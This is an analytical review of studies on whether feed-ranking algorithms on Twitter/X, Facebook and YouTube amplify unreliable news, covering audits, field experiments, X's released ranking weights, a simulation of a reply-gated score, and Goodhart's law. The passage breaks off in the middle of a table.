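Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran artificial accounts on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. Each account began by following one Senate candidate, then added accounts that its contacts had retweeted or that Twitter suggested. Of the 18 accounts that produced usable data, five followed mostly left-leaning accounts, five followed mostly right-leaning ones, and eight followed a mixture. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, software recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers then checked every link against the Iffy index of unreliable sites.

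The table pools the tweets in each group. The first figure in each pair is for the chronological feed and the second for the ranked feed.

| Accounts followed | Tweets with a link | Low-quality share of links | Low-quality links as share of all tweets | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 19.3% → 1.2% | 3.7% → 8.9% | 0.71% → 0.11% | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Mixed | 23.8% → 6.1% | 10.5% → 20.2% | 2.50% → 1.23% | 0.49 | 1.9 |
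| Right-leaning | 19.5% → 2.1% | 29.6% → 31.1% | 5.76% → 0.67% | 0.12 | 1.05 |

Low-quality links made up a smaller share of all tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed for every group, but the ranked feed also had far fewer links of any kind. For left-leaning accounts, the proportion of tweets with a link was about a sixteenth of its chronological level, while the low-quality share of those links was 2.4 times as high. Multiplying the two gives 0.15, the overall ratio of low-quality links per tweet in the ranked feed to that in the chronological feed.

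The overall ratio is the right one for somebody who wants to know how many low-quality links people see. The ratio among links is better for judging whether ranking favours unreliable sites over reliable ones. By that measure it did for left-leaning and mixed accounts, and made no detectable difference for right-leaning ones. (The left-leaning accounts saw only 14 low-quality links in their ranked feeds, so the 2.4 is imprecise.)

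An earlier audit, *Curating Quality?* (2021), found much the same pattern. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos used artificial accounts modelled on typical left-wing and right-wing users. According to Duskin and colleagues' summary, Twitter's ranked timeline contained less news overall but gave a larger share of exposure to both major news brands and junk news sites.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues on X in late 2023, in which 243 people spent a week with each timeline, gave a less clear answer. News links made up 0.94% of tweets in the ranked timeline and 3.26% in the chronological one. The researchers had predicted that ranking would favour unreliable news, but they found no statistically significant difference in the average reliability of the news links. Their abstract describes the ranked news as slightly more reliable, which is more than this result supports. If the mix of sources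 didn't change, unreliable news links would still have made up a roughly 70% smaller share of tweets in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one, because there were proportionally fewer news links of any kind.

This null result doesn't rule out a moderate preference for unreliable sites. Only about 14,800 tweets in the study linked to a site rated by Ad Fontes Media, or about 20 per person per week. An average can also miss a change at the bottom of the scale. Ten links that each score 40 out of 64 have the same average reliability as eight links that score 48 and two that score 8, but only the second feed contains links with very low scores.

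### Rumours and posts without links

Checking links misses rumours typed into a tweet or posted as a screenshot. Duskin and colleagues therefore also matched tweets against 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the election, such as the claim that using a Sharpie pen would invalidate a ballot.

Right-leaning accounts saw at least one of these rumours in 34 of 240 chronological sessions and 68 of 240 ranked sessions. For mixed accounts, the number rose from 10 to 23 of 384 sessions, and for left-leaning accounts it fell from 6 to 1 of 240, but neither change was statistically significant. For right-leaning accounts, then, ranking cut exposure to low-quality links by 88%, as a share of tweets, but doubled the number of sessions in which they saw a rumour, so a researcher could not have inferred one result from the other.

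The rumour result also has weaknesses. The collection identifies tweets about a rumour, so it may include some that debunk it. Counting sessions with at least one rumour can't give an amplification ratio, because a session with one rumour counts the same as a session with ten. The accounts never liked or replied to anything, so Twitter could personalise their feeds based only on whom they followed. Whom they followed made a large difference by itself, since right-leaning accounts saw rumours nearly six times as often as left-leaning ones in the chronological feeds.

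Two later studies suggest that posts without links matter more than they used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Some participants also installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, about 268,500 posts in total from each type of feed. After adjustment for differences between users, posts by news organisations were 58.1% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts by political activists were 27.4% more common.

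This comparison didn't label posts or sources for reliability. The news organisations that lost exposure could include unreliable ones, and an activist's post may be accurate. Website ratings cover the news organisations much better than they cover the activists, so a study that relies on those ratings is likely to miss a growing part of what the ranked feed contains.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 artificial accounts to study X's recommendations of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The audit ran from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Chronological feeds contain no such posts, so the baseline was the feeds of politically balanced accounts. Commentators and influencers were prominent among the recommendations. The leading liberal and conservative voices got over 50% more exposure in the feeds of accounts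 on their own side than in the baseline feeds. For new accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning users made up 30.2% of exposure among the 20 most recommended users, and left-leaning users made up 12.9%.

Ye and colleagues measured partisan exposure and didn't check whether any of the posts were true. It would be circular to estimate misinformation from their figures by assuming that right-leaning commentators are less accurate.

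The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also gives direct evidence of a problem with chronological baselines. Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched, although the sample for this comparison was small. Lum and Lazovich simulated this effect. If it also happens with unreliable accounts, comparisons with a chronological feed would underestimate amplification.

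### Views of tweets about COVID-19 and climate change

In January 2023, Twitter briefly let researchers download view counts. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) used these counts to study about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change posted over 14 days. Corsi labelled the links with Lin and colleagues' combined site ratings, counting scores of 0.4 or less as low-credibility and 0.6 or more as high-credibility. This gave 87,769 low-credibility tweets and 187,643 high-credibility ones.

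Corsi sorted tweets into 16 groups, using four bands of engagement and four of author followers, and compared the views of low- and high-credibility tweets within these groups in 1,000 random resamples. On average, low-credibility tweets got 19.2% more views than comparable high-credibility tweets on COVID-19, and 95.8% more on climate change. The COVID-19 result could be due to chance, since low-credibility tweets did not get more views in nearly one in six resamples, compared with about one in fifty for climate change.

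Most of the difference came from tweets in the top band for both engagement and followers. The matching is least reliable there, because the top quarter of authors could include one person with 20,000 followers and another with 20 million. If the low-credibility authors in that band had more followers than the others, their tweets would get more views even if ranking didn't amplify them. The same problem may affect the finding that the advantage was well over 100 percentage points greater among accounts Twitter had verified under its old system. Those accounts belonged mainly to public figures and institutions with large followings.

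Matching on engagement is also circular, as described earlier, because a tweet's reactions depend partly on its views. The most common low-credibility site in the COVID-19 tweets was Rumble, a video platform, so even accurate videos on it counted as low-credibility. The results are reasonable evidence that low-credibility tweets about climate change got unusually many views, but much weaker evidence that Twitter's ranking was the reason.

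### YouTube

Wang and colleagues cite audits of YouTube in which users who watched misinformation videos were later recommended more of them. This establishes a feedback loop but not amplification. Suppose a strong loop raises the share of false videos in a new user's recommendations from 1% to 20% after the user has watched nothing but false ones. If people with that viewing history would pick false videos 40% of the time when choosing for themselves, the recommendations still contain half as many as they would have chosen.

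Hosseinmardi and colleagues made that comparison by replaying real viewing histories, but only for political leaning. Repeating the experiment with accuracy labels on the videos would come much closer to measuring an amplification ratio for misinformation on YouTube.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiment on this question, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to either the normal ranked feed or a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Sources with at least two strikes for misinformation counted as untrustworthy. Moving users to the chronological feed increased the amount of untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, its share of the feed rose by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer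 on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, an amplification ratio of 0.59.

The ratio of 0.59 describes the mix of content rather than the total amount people saw. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, and they would have had to see about 41% fewer posts for their total exposure to untrustworthy sources to stay the same. Share and total exposure can move in opposite directions. Duskin and colleagues describe an experiment by Bandy and Lazovich (2023) in which Twitter's ranking lowered the proportion of abusive posts people saw but increased the total number.

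The ratio of 0.59 also doesn't show whether engagement ranking by itself favoured reliable sources, because Meta's ranked feed combined engagement predictions with penalties for misinformation, and the experiment switched both off together. If engagement ranking had raised the share of untrustworthy content by 50% and the penalties had then cut it by 60%, the ratio would still have been about 0.6 (1.5 × 0.4).

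This result is harder to interpret because Meta's penalties and the researchers' definition of an untrustworthy source both relied on Meta's record of strikes. The ranked feed was therefore likely to show less from the sources that counted as untrustworthy. A misleading page that fact-checkers had never flagged would have escaped the penalty and counted as trustworthy in the results.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

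In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Facebook wasn't using its normal ranking during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the feed that served as the control condition, but Guess and colleagues didn't report them.

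Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links and views and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% after 3 November 2020 and stayed lower until the following March. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9% gap, and that readers should not assume Facebook's ordinary ranking has the same effect.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original article that a different ranking system might have given different results, but this doesn't address the complaint that the system changed partway through and readers didn't know.

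The 24% drop in the untrustworthy share that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on election day, so it covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures caused that drop, removing their effect would raise the ratio from 0.59 to roughly 0.68. If the drop had lasted throughout the experiment, the adjusted ratio would be 0.59 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.78. To explain the whole gap between 0.59 and 1, the measures would have had to cut untrustworthy content by about 73% in the 51 days from election day.

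On these figures, without the emergency measures Facebook's ranked feed would still have contained proportionately less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been smaller. This estimate is approximate, partly because Bagchi and colleagues labelled websites using MBFC ratings, while Guess and colleagues used strikes against sources. The 24% also comes from a comparison over time, so a surge of misinformation before the election could have exaggerated it. And the public doesn't know exactly when Meta introduced most of the 63 changes. The best check would be to calculate the ratio separately for the weeks before and after the election.

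If the emergency measures worked, Meta could reduce exposure to unreliable news by changing its ranking. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023) studied people's web-browsing records and, according to Duskin and colleagues, found that Facebook amplified low-quality publishers overall but that changes to its ranking reduced visits to them. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company withdrew the emergency measures for the sake of growth.

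### Why the results differ

The table shows how the main comparisons were set up. A ratio above 1 means unreliable content did better under ranking than under the baseline.

| Study | Platform and period | Baseline | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duskin and colleagues | Twitter, November 2022 | Chronological feed | Low-quality links among all tweets | 0.12 to 0.49 |
| Same study | Same | Same | Low-quality links among all links | 1.05 to 2.4 |
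| Corsi | Twitter, January 2023 | Similar tweets linking to reliable sites | Combined site ratings | 1.19 (COVID-19), 1.96 (climate) |
| Wang and colleagues | X, late 2023 | Chronological feed | Average reliability of news links | No significant difference |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, September–December 2020 | Chronological feed | Sources with two or more strikes | 0.59 |

The first and third rows, which concern the same platform less than three months apart, seem to contradict each other mostly because they use different baselines. Corsi compared tweets containing links with other tweets containing links, so any general disadvantage for links affected both groups and cancelled out. The results in the second row come from the same kind of comparison and point in the same direction as Corsi's. Twitter's ranking in this period seems to have shown people fewer links, with unreliable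 sites making up at least as large a share of those that remained.

The null result from late 2023 is harder to interpret. X had changed its ownership and ranking by then, so the preference for unreliable links may have disappeared. But Wang and colleagues also used a different label, recruited real people, and had few news links per person, so nobody can say which of these changes or differences was responsible.

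Facebook's filters probably explain much of its low ratio. Meta has since ended its US fact-checking programme, so the 0.59 is a poor guide to what Americans see in their Facebook feeds today. The ratio could well be higher now, but nobody can measure it with the same label, because that programme supplied the ratings behind the strikes.

### From exposure to belief

All these ratios measure what people see, not whether it changes their beliefs. Most of the experimental evidence suggests that modest changes in exposure have little effect on beliefs within a few months.

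Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, first measured how exposure to untrustworthy sources was distributed among American adults. AdNews (2026) reports the main figures in *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing*. For the median user, these sources supplied 1.1% of the content seen on Facebook and 0.1% of that on Instagram. On Facebook, 23% of users, about 53 million accounts, received 80% of the exposure. For the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources supplied at least 14% of what they saw on Facebook. Most exposure came from sources that users followed, not from recommendations or reshares.

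The researchers then ran an experiment with more than 15,000 consenting users, over the same three months as Guess and colleagues' study. For half of them, Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feed, which reduced exposure there by about 70%. Facebook users' average daily views of such content fell from 5.6 to 2.6, and Instagram users' from 22.9 to 10.6. (Those are reductions of about 54%, perhaps because the daily averages include views outside the feed.)

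The researchers tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media. None changed measurably, even among users who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand. Similarly, Guess and colleagues found that three months with a chronological feed made no significant difference to users' political knowledge or polarisation.

Rizoiu calls the new experiment good science but warns that platforms may use it to excuse themselves. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and it left in place misleading material that fact-checkers hadn't caught. The experiment also ran while the emergency measures were already reducing untrustworthy content for everyone. The participants were volunteers, who may differ from other users. Rizoiu also notes that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees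 and that the measurements depended on Meta's own systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

Because exposure is concentrated among a minority of users, an average effect is hard to detect. If the treatment shifted beliefs by 0.1 standard deviations among the most exposed 23% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be only 0.023. With 8,000 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.044, so it would probably miss this one. Comparing only the most exposed 23% would help, but would still reliably detect only shifts of about 0.09 or more. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would improve these figures somewhat. The experiment is good evidence against large effects over three months, but it could have missed a small effect on the most exposed users.

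Removing content may also fail to undo an effect it has already had. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, but people who switched the other way didn't move back. One likely reason is that users keep following the accounts they discovered through the ranked feed, although the two groups had initially chosen different feeds and may have differed in other ways. The study measured opinions rather than false beliefs, but its result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that only take something away from long-standing users.

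An experiment on individual users also doesn't measure how ranking influences what people post, a limitation that *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes in Guess and colleagues' study. If politicians write more misleading posts because such posts do well in ranked feeds, the change could affect even people who never use the platform.

Evidence from outside the platforms also suggests small effects. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined repeated surveys with records of online activity for two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its statistical model separates changes within the same person over time from differences between people, so lasting traits such as education or a general distrust of experts can't explain the changes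 within a person. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Panel data can't rule out causes that change over time. Someone who becomes worried about a new virus may use Twitter more and also read more official health advice, and the advice could hide any harm from Twitter. Garrett also studied social media use in general, not exposure to false posts. If people usually spend an extra hour on YouTube watching music or football, the average effect of that hour on beliefs about vaccines will be close to zero, even if the few who spend it on vaccine rumours are badly misled.

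## Can published ranking code show which part of a feed favours unreliable posts?

The 2020 Facebook experiment couldn't separate the effects of engagement ranking from those of misinformation penalties. With published code, researchers can rebuild a ranking system and change one component at a time. X is the only major social network to have released parts of its code, and Li and Gao used that code to test whether the scoring formula helps unreliable sources. They found a small effect in their simulation, but much of it may have a different cause from the one they propose.

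### What X has released

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the release included code for training the prediction models, but neither the trained models nor the data. Twitter had to publish the ranking weights in a separate file because it adjusts them often and stores them outside the code. Researchers could hardly afford the data to test the code, because Twitter had recently raised the price of access to $500,000 a year (Messing, 2023, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*).

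On 20 January 2026, X released the code of a new system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. PPC Land (2026) lists 15 reactions that the system predicts, from likes to reports, and notes that the release omitted the weights, the trained model and the training data. X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). An update on 15 May added a small trained model that outsiders could run, content classifiers and the code that places ads, but X (2026) still gave the scoring formula without numbers.

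X republished the weights on 13 August 2026. In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) reports that X also published its visibility filters and the code that trains and runs its production model, along with synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders still lack the real user records the model uses and the live traffic it ranks.

They also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In July, Elon Musk promised to open the whole codebase and invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) points out that X's earlier offers of transparency fell short.

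### What the weights reveal

The 2023 weights below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023), and the 2026 weights come from Antipov.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | none | 5 |
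| Sharing a copied link | none | 20 |
| "Not interested", mute or block | −74 (one combined weight) | −43.2, −58.8 and −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

(Many articles say that a reply was worth 27 reposts in 2023. That was true of the first file, which Twitter soon replaced. In the updated file, a reply was worth 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes.)

X's ranking weights apply to the predicted probability of each reaction, not to counts of reactions. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.009. After the August release, some users divided the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that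 the weights apply to probabilities.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, describes several adjustments made to the weighted sum before it becomes the final score. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. This holds back prolific accounts, which a newest-first feed favours. When the viewer and author follow each other, a bonus can raise the reply weight for original posts from 5 to 20, above its 2023 level.

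None of these rules mentions accuracy, and Gregor Wiedemann argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that any bias now lies in the trained model and isn't visible in the source code. To find out how the formula treats unreliable posts, somebody has to run posts labelled for reliability through a working ranker.

### Can likes make up for missing replies?

Li and Gao divide reactions into two classes. Likes and reposts are fast, because they take one click and often no reading. Replies and quotes are slow, because the user has to write something. An additive score lets either class substitute for the other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. With the 2023 weights, the rate between likes and replies is

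w_like ÷ w_reply = 0.5 ÷ 13.5 = 1/27

A post that is one percentage point less likely to get a reply can therefore make up for it by being 27 points more likely to get a like. With the August 2026 weights, 10 points would be enough.

They argue that this helps unreliable sources, whose posts draw quick reactions but few considered responses. Their remedy is a gate, which multiplies the additive score S by a number between 0 and 1:

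gated score = S × σ((S_slow − θ) ÷ c)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c sets how sharply the gate closes below it. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from near 0 for very negative x to 0.5 at x = 0, and approaches 1 for large x. The invented posts below have the same additive score. The gate uses Li and Gao's main settings, θ = 1 and c = 0.5.

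| | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a repost | 50% | 16% |
| Chance of a reply | 4% | 8% |
| Additive score | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Part from replies | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Gate value | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| **Gated score** | **0.38** | **0.72** |

In the earlier example, the false rumour about the water supply ranked high for the opposite reason, because it drew many replies. Data is needed to determine which pattern is typical of unreliable posts.

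### Rebuilding the ranker

Li and Gao used 40.3 million X posts about the US election from May to November 2024, when X was still using the ranking system it had published in 2023. They labelled posts by the sites they linked to, using an expanded version of the Iffy list for low credibility and a hand-picked list of mainstream outlets for high credibility. Only 2.2% of the posts got a label (0.82% low credibility and 1.38% high).

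Reactions to the labelled posts did differ. Li and Gao compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on the average low-credibility post and 46.4% on the average high-credibility one. The average counts were closer, with 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts on low-credibility posts and 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts on high-credibility posts. The percentages exclude likes, which were about equal. With likes included, the average counts imply that replies were roughly 12% of reactions to low-credibility posts and 15% of reactions to high-credibility posts.

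Li and Gao trained their own version of the 2023 ranker to predict likes, reposts, replies and quotes, so that they could see what a different formula would do. Their simulator converts each post's score into a number of views, then draws random reactions to those views. Agreement between simulated and real reply counts is unsurprising because they set the simulator's parameters to make those counts match. View counts are a better test because they weren't used to set the parameters.

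On 18,884 labelled posts, low-credibility sources received 20.6% of the real views and 22.1% of the simulated ones. The average low-credibility post had 0.33 times as many views as the average high-credibility post on X, and 0.37 times as many in the simulator. The simulated views agree well with the real ones under the existing formula, but this doesn't show that the simulator would correctly predict the effect of a new one. A model given each author's follower count could probably reproduce the gap in views even if it misrepresented the scoring.

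### What changed under the gate

Li and Gao ran 2,500 posts of each class through the simulator under several formulas. They measured the gap as the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts, and say a formula "narrows" the gap if it lowers this number. The wording is confusing because high-credibility posts were already ahead under the published formula, so the gate "narrowed" the gap by increasing their lead.

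The gate cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5.0% at its main setting and by 8.2% at the strictest setting reported, both in relative terms. High-credibility posts gained 6.5% at the strictest setting, so the low-credibility share must have fallen from about 44% to about 40.5%. Relative to that gated feed, the additive formula has an amplification ratio of about 1.09.

Compared with that baseline, low-credibility posts get slightly more exposure than they would under a rule that requires replies and quotes. Li and Gao didn't simulate a newest-first feed, so the result doesn't show whether these posts would get less exposure there. It also doesn't show that they get more exposure than reliable posts. Even among posts with equal total engagement, the additive formula gave high-credibility posts an average score of 4.42, compared with 3.94 for low-credibility ones.

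Changing the weights instead of adding a gate usually shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. This happened with 74.3% of the 2,083 alternative sets of weights, and only 1.0% achieved even half of the gate's effect. But this result depends as much on the starting weights as on re-weighting itself. Replies already had 79% of the total weight in the simulation (13.5 of 17 points), so nearly any other way of dividing it gives replies less. X's designers had already made most of the adjustment that Li and Gao's theory would recommend.

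### How much does the mechanism explain?

If likes and reposts were making up for missing replies, removing them from the score should fix most of the problem. Li and Gao set both weights to zero, which produced only 6.9% of the gate's effect.

The study also tested a placebo gate, which penalised posts for lacking likes and reposts. The placebo moved different posts down, which supports the claim that the real gate responds to the mix of reactions. However, its effect on the exposure gap was only 12.1 views per post smaller than the real gate's. Compared with the real gate's main result of 37.8, the placebo was about two-thirds as effective, even though it did the reverse of what the theory recommends.

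The likely reason is the way the simulator assigns views. It gives a post with the median score about 100 views and scales other posts' views in proportion to their scores. Suppose three posts score 1, 2 and 6, and so get 50, 100 and 300 views. If a gate changes the scores to 0.2, 1 and 6, the views become 20, 100 and 600. The lowest-scoring post's share of views falls from 11% to 3%, but the order stays the same, so a feed that sorts posts by score would not change. Any steep gate can benefit posts that already score well, and in this simulation those more often come from reliable sources.

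Li and Gao report that the top 10% of posts were the same with and without the gate, as were at least 98% of the top 20%. They present this as an advantage because a platform would lose little engagement. But on X, the most-viewed tenth of labelled posts received 98% of the views. If those are largely the posts that score highest, the gate would hardly change what people see, and the reduction of 8% is probably too optimistic.

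The rebuilt ranker is also much simpler than the real one. It uses 18 facts about the account and the post, such as follower count, account age, length and time of day. It does not use the words in the post or any information about the person viewing it. A false story and a later correction from the same account would get the same score if they had the same length, format and posting time. The simulation also leaves out the weights in the formula published in 2023, which gave 75 to a reply that the post's author engages with and large negative weights to complaints.

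Some of the simplifications could hide a real effect. Posts in the collection had about ten times as many likes as replies, but the rebuilt ranker predicted likes only about twice as often as replies. Likes and reposts therefore make up about 12–14% of the simulated score. If the score were calculated from the average counts in the data instead, their share would be about 35% with the same weights and about 56% with the August 2026 weights. Li and Gao found that the 2026 weights made no significant difference to the gap, but likes and reposts probably contribute more to the score on the real platform, so the lower reply weight could matter more there than in their simulation.

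The direction of the gate's effect was the same in all 46 variations tested, including five retrainings and a transformer-based ranker, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of training. This consistency is weaker evidence for the assumptions that the variations share, such as the link between score and views.

### Thoughtful replies and angry ones

Li and Gao raise the worry that their result is circular, because a gate that requires replies will by design demote posts that get few. They answer that the gate applies the same rule to both classes of posts, and demotes low-credibility ones more often only because more of them rely on quick reactions. That answer doesn't establish whether a lack of replies is related to falsehood.

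Li and Gao's most informative test of this used labels on claims instead of sources. They had a language model rate 400 of the posts without showing it how credible the linked sites were. The gate demoted the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others. Li and Gao then looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, 805 of them rated misleading. The posts with notes relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the gate would again have demoted them slightly less. Li and Gao conclude that predicted engagement carries little information about whether a claim is true, and they don't present the gate as a misinformation detector.

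One plausible explanation is that people reply to false claims to dispute them. Writing "this is wrong, and here is the council's test report" takes effort, but isn't evidence that the original post was accurate. Replies can also express outrage, which X's feed counts as interest, according to Stanford HAI. In Li and Gao's data, posts with angry or disgusted language drew slightly more reposts relative to replies, so anger in the post itself doesn't seem to produce the replies. Li and Gao didn't examine what the replies said.

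The simulation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, including what they post, and that the ranker never retrains, so the results describe only the immediate effect of a new formula. Li and Gao expect the gate to be harder to manipulate than the additive score because replies take more work than clicks. But a rumour account could get its followers to reply by ending each post with "Agree or disagree?"

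### The structure of the platform

In Li and Gao's model, reposts don't bring a post any new viewers. The results were identical with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 users because each post's views depend only on its own score. The model can therefore isolate the formula's effect, but it omits how posts spread from one group of followers to the next.

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* models that process directly. It varies who can see whose messages and whether feeds put the newest or the most reshared messages first. Each of the eight combinations ran ten times with about 10,000 accounts. Each message had a quality score from −1 to +1 for how informative it was. The table shows the average quality of the messages people saw.

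| Structure | Newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate communities, like Reddit | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Friends, groups and pages, like Facebook | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Followers, like Twitter | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| Everyone connected to everyone, like TikTok | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Ranking by popularity slightly improved quality on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms. This follows largely from the assumption that users reshare a message only if its quality exceeds their personal minimum, so a message with many reshares has passed many quality checks. If users instead preferred novelty, as Vosoughi and colleagues' results for false stories suggest, the same ranking could easily lower quality.

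On the TikTok-like platform, the earliest messages filled everyone's feed and kept later ones out. Average quality ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 across the ten runs, so whether good or bad messages took over depended on chance. The popularity rule had no age limit, whereas X's published code removes old posts before scoring them. A real feed that favours fresh posts and tailors them to each viewer may never get stuck this way. The collapse to 0.032 is better read as a warning about that rule than as an estimate for TikTok.

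Unlike an audit, both simulations can show what would happen to the same posts if only one component changed. But the results depend on assumptions about users that researchers can't get from published code. Li and Gao suggest checking their mechanism against past changes to a platform's scoring, or in a field test with a platform's cooperation. X's cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 would suit the first check if X disclosed when it made the change and researchers had view counts from before and after.

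## Why can an engagement measure stop tracking accuracy once it is optimised or gamed?

Li and Gao's simulation assumes that people keep posting the same things under any ranking formula. In practice, posters notice what does well and adjust what they post, and a platform can select more and more strongly for the reactions it predicts. Either change can break a link between engagement and accuracy that held when it was first measured.

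### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a number becomes a worse guide to what it used to indicate once people start trying to raise it. In a feed, the number is engagement, which might have indicated accuracy. The economist Charles Goodhart published an early version of the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four forms of the law. The mildest is selection on noise. Suppose a post's engagement equals its accuracy plus luck, such as whether a celebrity happened to be online to share it. If accuracy and luck are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, then

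expected accuracy = engagement × Var(accuracy) ÷ (Var(accuracy) + Var(luck))

If a post's engagement score is the sum of its accuracy and unrelated factors, and the two vary equally, a post two units above average in engagement is on average only one unit above average in accuracy. The score overstates how accurate the top posts are, but selecting posts with higher scores still improves average accuracy.

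A relationship can also hold among ordinary posts and fail at extreme values. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example about a language model's answers that also applies to posts. Good ordinary posts make up 49% of the pool, with an accuracy of 0.9 and a score of 0.62. Mediocre ones make up another 49%, with an accuracy of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The remaining 2% have an accuracy of 0.4 but are so eye-catching that they score 0.64. Across the whole pool, score and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.88, which would satisfy most researchers. The table shows the results when a feed picks the highest-scoring post from random pools of different sizes.

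| Posts in the pool | Average score of the top post | Average accuracy of the top post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

When there are only a few posts to choose from, selecting by score mostly favours good ordinary posts over mediocre ones. A pool of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one of the rare posts, and a rare post then ranks first. X starts from roughly 1,500 candidate posts per request. A researcher who checks 50 random posts would expect to find one rare post and could easily dismiss it as an outlier.

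In the third form, the measure tracks accuracy only because something else causes both. Suppose doctors give more accurate health advice than other people and also answer more questions under their posts. Posts with more replies will then tend to be more accurate, because expertise leads to both. If a platform promotes posts with many replies, other people can start answering questions too, which raises the number of replies without making anyone more expert.

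Gaming is deliberate behaviour that raises the measure without improving what it is meant to track. Past data may not show this risk, because few people try to attract replies before a platform ranks posts by them.

### How added heat can reverse a proxy

A two-factor example shows how a valid measure can become a misleading one while its formula stays the same. Let the score be

S = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.8 × emotional heat

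where heat is how strongly a post stirs its readers. Both factors are standardised, so one unit is one standard deviation. Let the correlation between them be −r. A post that is one unit more accurate then has, on average, r units less heat, so its expected score changes by 0.6 − 0.8r.

| r | Change in score per unit of accuracy | Correlation of score with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
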